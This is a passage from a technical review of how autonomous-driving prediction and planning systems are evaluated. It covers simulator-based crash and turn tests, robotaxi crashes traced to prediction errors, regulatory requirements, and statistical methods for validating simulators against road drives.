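PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic and loses to it by about 8 in nuPlan-R traffic. The recorded human drive in the last row suggests a reason. It can't adapt, so it scores well only if the traffic stays close to the recording. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle react, and the rest replay their recordings. This probably favours planners that imitate the recorded driver, because they tend to stay close to where the recorded car was when the surrounding traffic moved around it.

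Both teams have evidence that their traffic is more realistic than IDM traffic. For example, time-to-collision values in nuPlan-R match real traffic much more closely. But neither team compared its ranking of planners with a ranking from the road, so their results don't show which ranking is right. Part of the evidence for SMART is its low displacement error on recordings, and the value of that measure for driving is in dispute.

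These studies varied the planner, not the predictor, but a team that compares predictors in only one kind of simulated traffic may also choose the one that best matches the simulator.

### Crash tests in rebuilt scenes

Some simulators reconstruct real places from recordings and generate the images a car's cameras would capture as it moves through them. With these simulators, researchers can test a complete system, including perception, in situations too dangerous to stage. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used one for crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

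They chose 14 recordings from nuScenes, removed the moving traffic and put one vehicle on a collision course. It was either stationary in the car's lane, driving head-on towards the car or crossing from the side. If the car kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes and scored each run as

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if there is no collision}\\ 4\cdot\max(0,\,1-v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

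where $v_i$ is the speed of impact and $v_r$ is what it would have been if the car had done nothing. A car that reduces the impact from 15 to 6 m/s scores 2.4.

They tested UniAD and VAD, two networks that detect other vehicles, predict their motion and plan the car's path from camera images. UniAD normally adds a step that moves its planned path away from places it predicts other vehicles will occupy. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested both networks with and without this step. For comparison, they also wrote a simple rule that used the networks' detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision:

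| System | All | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without the extra step | 88.6 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD, with it | 68.7 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, without the extra step | 92.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD, with it | 50.7 | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 69.9 | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |

The often-quoted collision rates of 89% and 93% are for the networks' own plans. In its normal form, UniAD crashed in 69% of runs.

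Poor forecasts don't explain most of these crashes. In the head-on tests, when the other vehicle was 15 to 25 metres away, UniAD detected it 97% of the time. In 91% of cases, its forecast for three seconds later overlapped the vehicle's true position or came within 2 metres of it. UniAD still crashed in 98% of the head-on runs because its plan was largely unaffected by those forecasts. When the extra step made VAD's plan take account of its forecasts, the collision rate fell from 92.5% to 50.7%, with no change to the forecasts. However, the step sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle. Forecasts for crossing vehicles were less reliable, so better prediction might have helped more in the side tests.

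The generated images don't seem to be the main cause of the crashes. On the original recordings, UniAD's three-second path error was 1.16 m with real images and 1.24 m with generated ones. But the generated images of very close objects had visible flaws, and the simulator couldn't show rain or pedestrians. The other vehicle never reacted, while a real driver on the wrong side of the road would probably try to swerve back.

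*CriticalScenes* (2026) found that a large gain in offline accuracy barely reduced collisions in these tests. After UniAD was trained further on generated dangerous scenes, its path error on such scenes fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m at three seconds, but its collision rate in the crash tests fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit stationary vehicles less often (23.1% of runs instead of 33.1%) but did slightly worse in the head-on and side tests. The path error is for the car itself, so the result doesn't show what a similar gain in predicting other road users would do.

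There is some direct evidence that rebuilt scenes make simulated driving more like real driving. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images rebuilt from recordings. With the rebuilt images, the car steered more steadily and its path was closer to the one it took on the road. These results come from only three runs in each setting, and the paper calls them preliminary.

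### Simple turns in three simulators

In November 2026, researchers at Southeast University in China and the carmaker Chery tested ordinary turns at junctions (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *LaWanle*). They collected 269 turns from three simulators built from real recordings: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. In HUGSIM, they ran each turn from eight slightly different starting positions. A car failed if it caused a collision, left the drivable area, stalled, didn't take the turn or never reached the junction.

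The six published models in the test turn camera images into a path for the car. The table compares their NAVSIM scores, which rate single four-second plans, with the percentage of turns they completed:

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
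| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Human driver (recorded) | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

On NAVSIM's own turns, the four models scored on its second version produced acceptable plans in 86 to 95% of cases, even under a strict rule. In the simulated drives, the same models completed 9 to 68% of turns under a more lenient rule.

Only about one failure in ten was an at-fault collision with another vehicle. In most of the rest, the car left the road, hit something beside it or didn't take the turn. To find the cause, Gao and colleagues reran turns that three models had completed, but rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. When they rotated it in the direction each model handled worse, the models failed between 18 and 32% of those turns. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. A 4° error puts a car about a metre off its line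 after 15 metres, unless the model corrects it.

They also reran 71 failed turns, rotating each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. The car then completed 36 of the turns. When they rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions, it completed only 3. The models could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but didn't correct enough for their own small errors.

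The study also gives a reason to doubt any single simulator. WA-JEPA completed the most turns in HUGSIM and the second-fewest in AlpaSim, while Alpamayo 1.5 came first in AlpaSim and tied for last in HUGSIM. The rankings of the six models in these two simulators are almost reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.84. With six models this could be chance, and few of the differences within HUGSIM are statistically reliable. But models tended to do best in the simulator their developers had used, completing 64% of turns there on average and 36% in the other two. The controller also affected the results. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, a model they had trained themselves completed half as many turns.

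That model is a better example of a result that holds across simulators. Gao and colleagues started from openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system, and trained a small part of it, first on recordings and then on positions the system had reached by driving in AlpaSim. The share of turns it completed rose from 19 to 76% in AlpaSim. It also rose in two simulators where it had not trained, from 11 to 56% in Odyssey and from 3 to 47% in HUGSIM. An improvement that appears in three simulators is less likely to come from a quirk of one, although many of the Odyssey scenes came from the same drives as the training scenes.

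### Crashes traced to a prediction

Road crashes show which prediction errors cause harm. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 is the best documented, because Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes both the fault and the repair. The fault was a confident prediction that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going.

Such an error would hardly change an average over all forecasts. If a predictor is wrong by 6 metres in one forecast out of 10,000, its average error rises by 0.6 mm. The minADE, which counts only the predicted path closest to what happened, might not rise at all if the predictor also included a path in which the car stops, even one it rated very unlikely. The negative log-likelihood penalises misplaced confidence, but averaging it could still hide a rare case.

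Zoox used simulation to investigate the crash. Within two days, it had confirmed the 40 mph threshold and resumed driverless operation in areas with lower speed limits. It then changed the software, tested the new version in simulation and on cars with human drivers, and installed it on the whole fleet by April 17. Simulation worked well once engineers knew what to look for, but by then the affected software had been on public roads since August 2024.

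In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. By Cruise's account, the car had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half hid the front. The software then predicted the rear half's motion from the expected motion of the hidden front half. When the bus stopped, the car braked too late. Cruise corrected the software and recalled 300 vehicles. The fault occurred only when the front half of an articulated bus was first visible and then hidden, so it would seldom have appeared in ordinary traffic.

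In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into another lane. In its recall filing, Waymo attributed the crashes to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo updated the software and recalled 444 vehicles. If a vehicle moves at 10 m/s but points 30° away from its direction of travel, a prediction based on where it points will be wrong by about 10 metres after two seconds. Almost all other vehicles do go roughly where they point, so predicting motion this way lowers the average error but increases the error in this case.

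All three companies described their faults as particular situations, such as a creeping car or an articulated bus bending. A team could turn each situation into tests by varying the speed, the angle and when the other vehicle stops. Such tests would catch a repeat of a known fault, but someone has to think of the situation first.

### What regulators and safety standards ask for

Regulators mostly judge the vehicle and the company's evidence that it is safe, and don't set a maximum displacement error for the predictor. In the United States, companies certify their own vehicles, report crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects. Zoox's filing therefore describes when the robotaxi might crash and how the company removed the risk, but doesn't include the predictor's score before or after the update.

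Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with tests of the vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on simulation also has to show that its simulation tools are credible. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Prediction scores can be part of that evidence, but the company has to explain how they relate to the risk of a crash.

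Euro NCAP's ratings, which are not legally required, also depend on what the car does. In the collision-avoidance tests that Ljungbergh and colleagues imitated, a car gets full marks for avoiding the crash and partial marks for reducing the impact speed, regardless of what its software predicted.

### Checking simulation against real drives

A team can measure how far to trust its simulator by driving on the road and then simulating the same situations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to correct the simulator's results. Their estimate of average performance on the road is

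$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here $F_i$ is a measurement from road drive $i$, $G_i$ is the simulator's result for the same situation, and $G'_j$ are results from $k$ further simulations. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight given to the simulator's results. Suppose the average time to collision is 3.0 seconds in 100 road drives. The simulator's average is 3.5 seconds for those same drives and 3.3 seconds for 10,000 further simulations. With $\beta=1$, the estimate is 3.0 − 3.5 + 3.3, or 2.8 seconds. The simulator's overestimate cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

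How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between road and simulator results. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

In the example, with a correlation of 0.9, adding simulation would make the 100 road drives as informative as about 500 road drives alone, but with a correlation of 0.3, only about 110. So even a simulator that looks realistic can add almost nothing if the situations that go badly in simulation aren't the ones that go badly on the road.

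The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues stress that rare, severe failures need separate tests. A team comparing predictors also still needs road drives. The simulator might make one predictor look better than it is and another look worse, for example because its vehicles never cut in. The team would need paired drives with both predictors.

None of the predictor comparisons by Tran and colleagues, Bouzidi and colleagues, or Da and colleagues took place on a road or test track. Poddar and colleagues swapped predictors in the real world, but on a small robot at walking pace. Without such a test on a car, it is unproven whether a predictor that outperforms others in simulation also makes a real car drive better.

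A test track would be a practical place to start. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 28 studies that ran partly simulated tests with a real vehicle on a road or track, often with virtual traffic around it. A team could swap predictors this way while keeping the car, the planner and the situations the same. The test would include the car's real braking and computing delays, and nobody would get hurt if the car failed to stop. The virtual drivers' reactions would still come from a model, so the team would also need some runs with human drivers at low speed.
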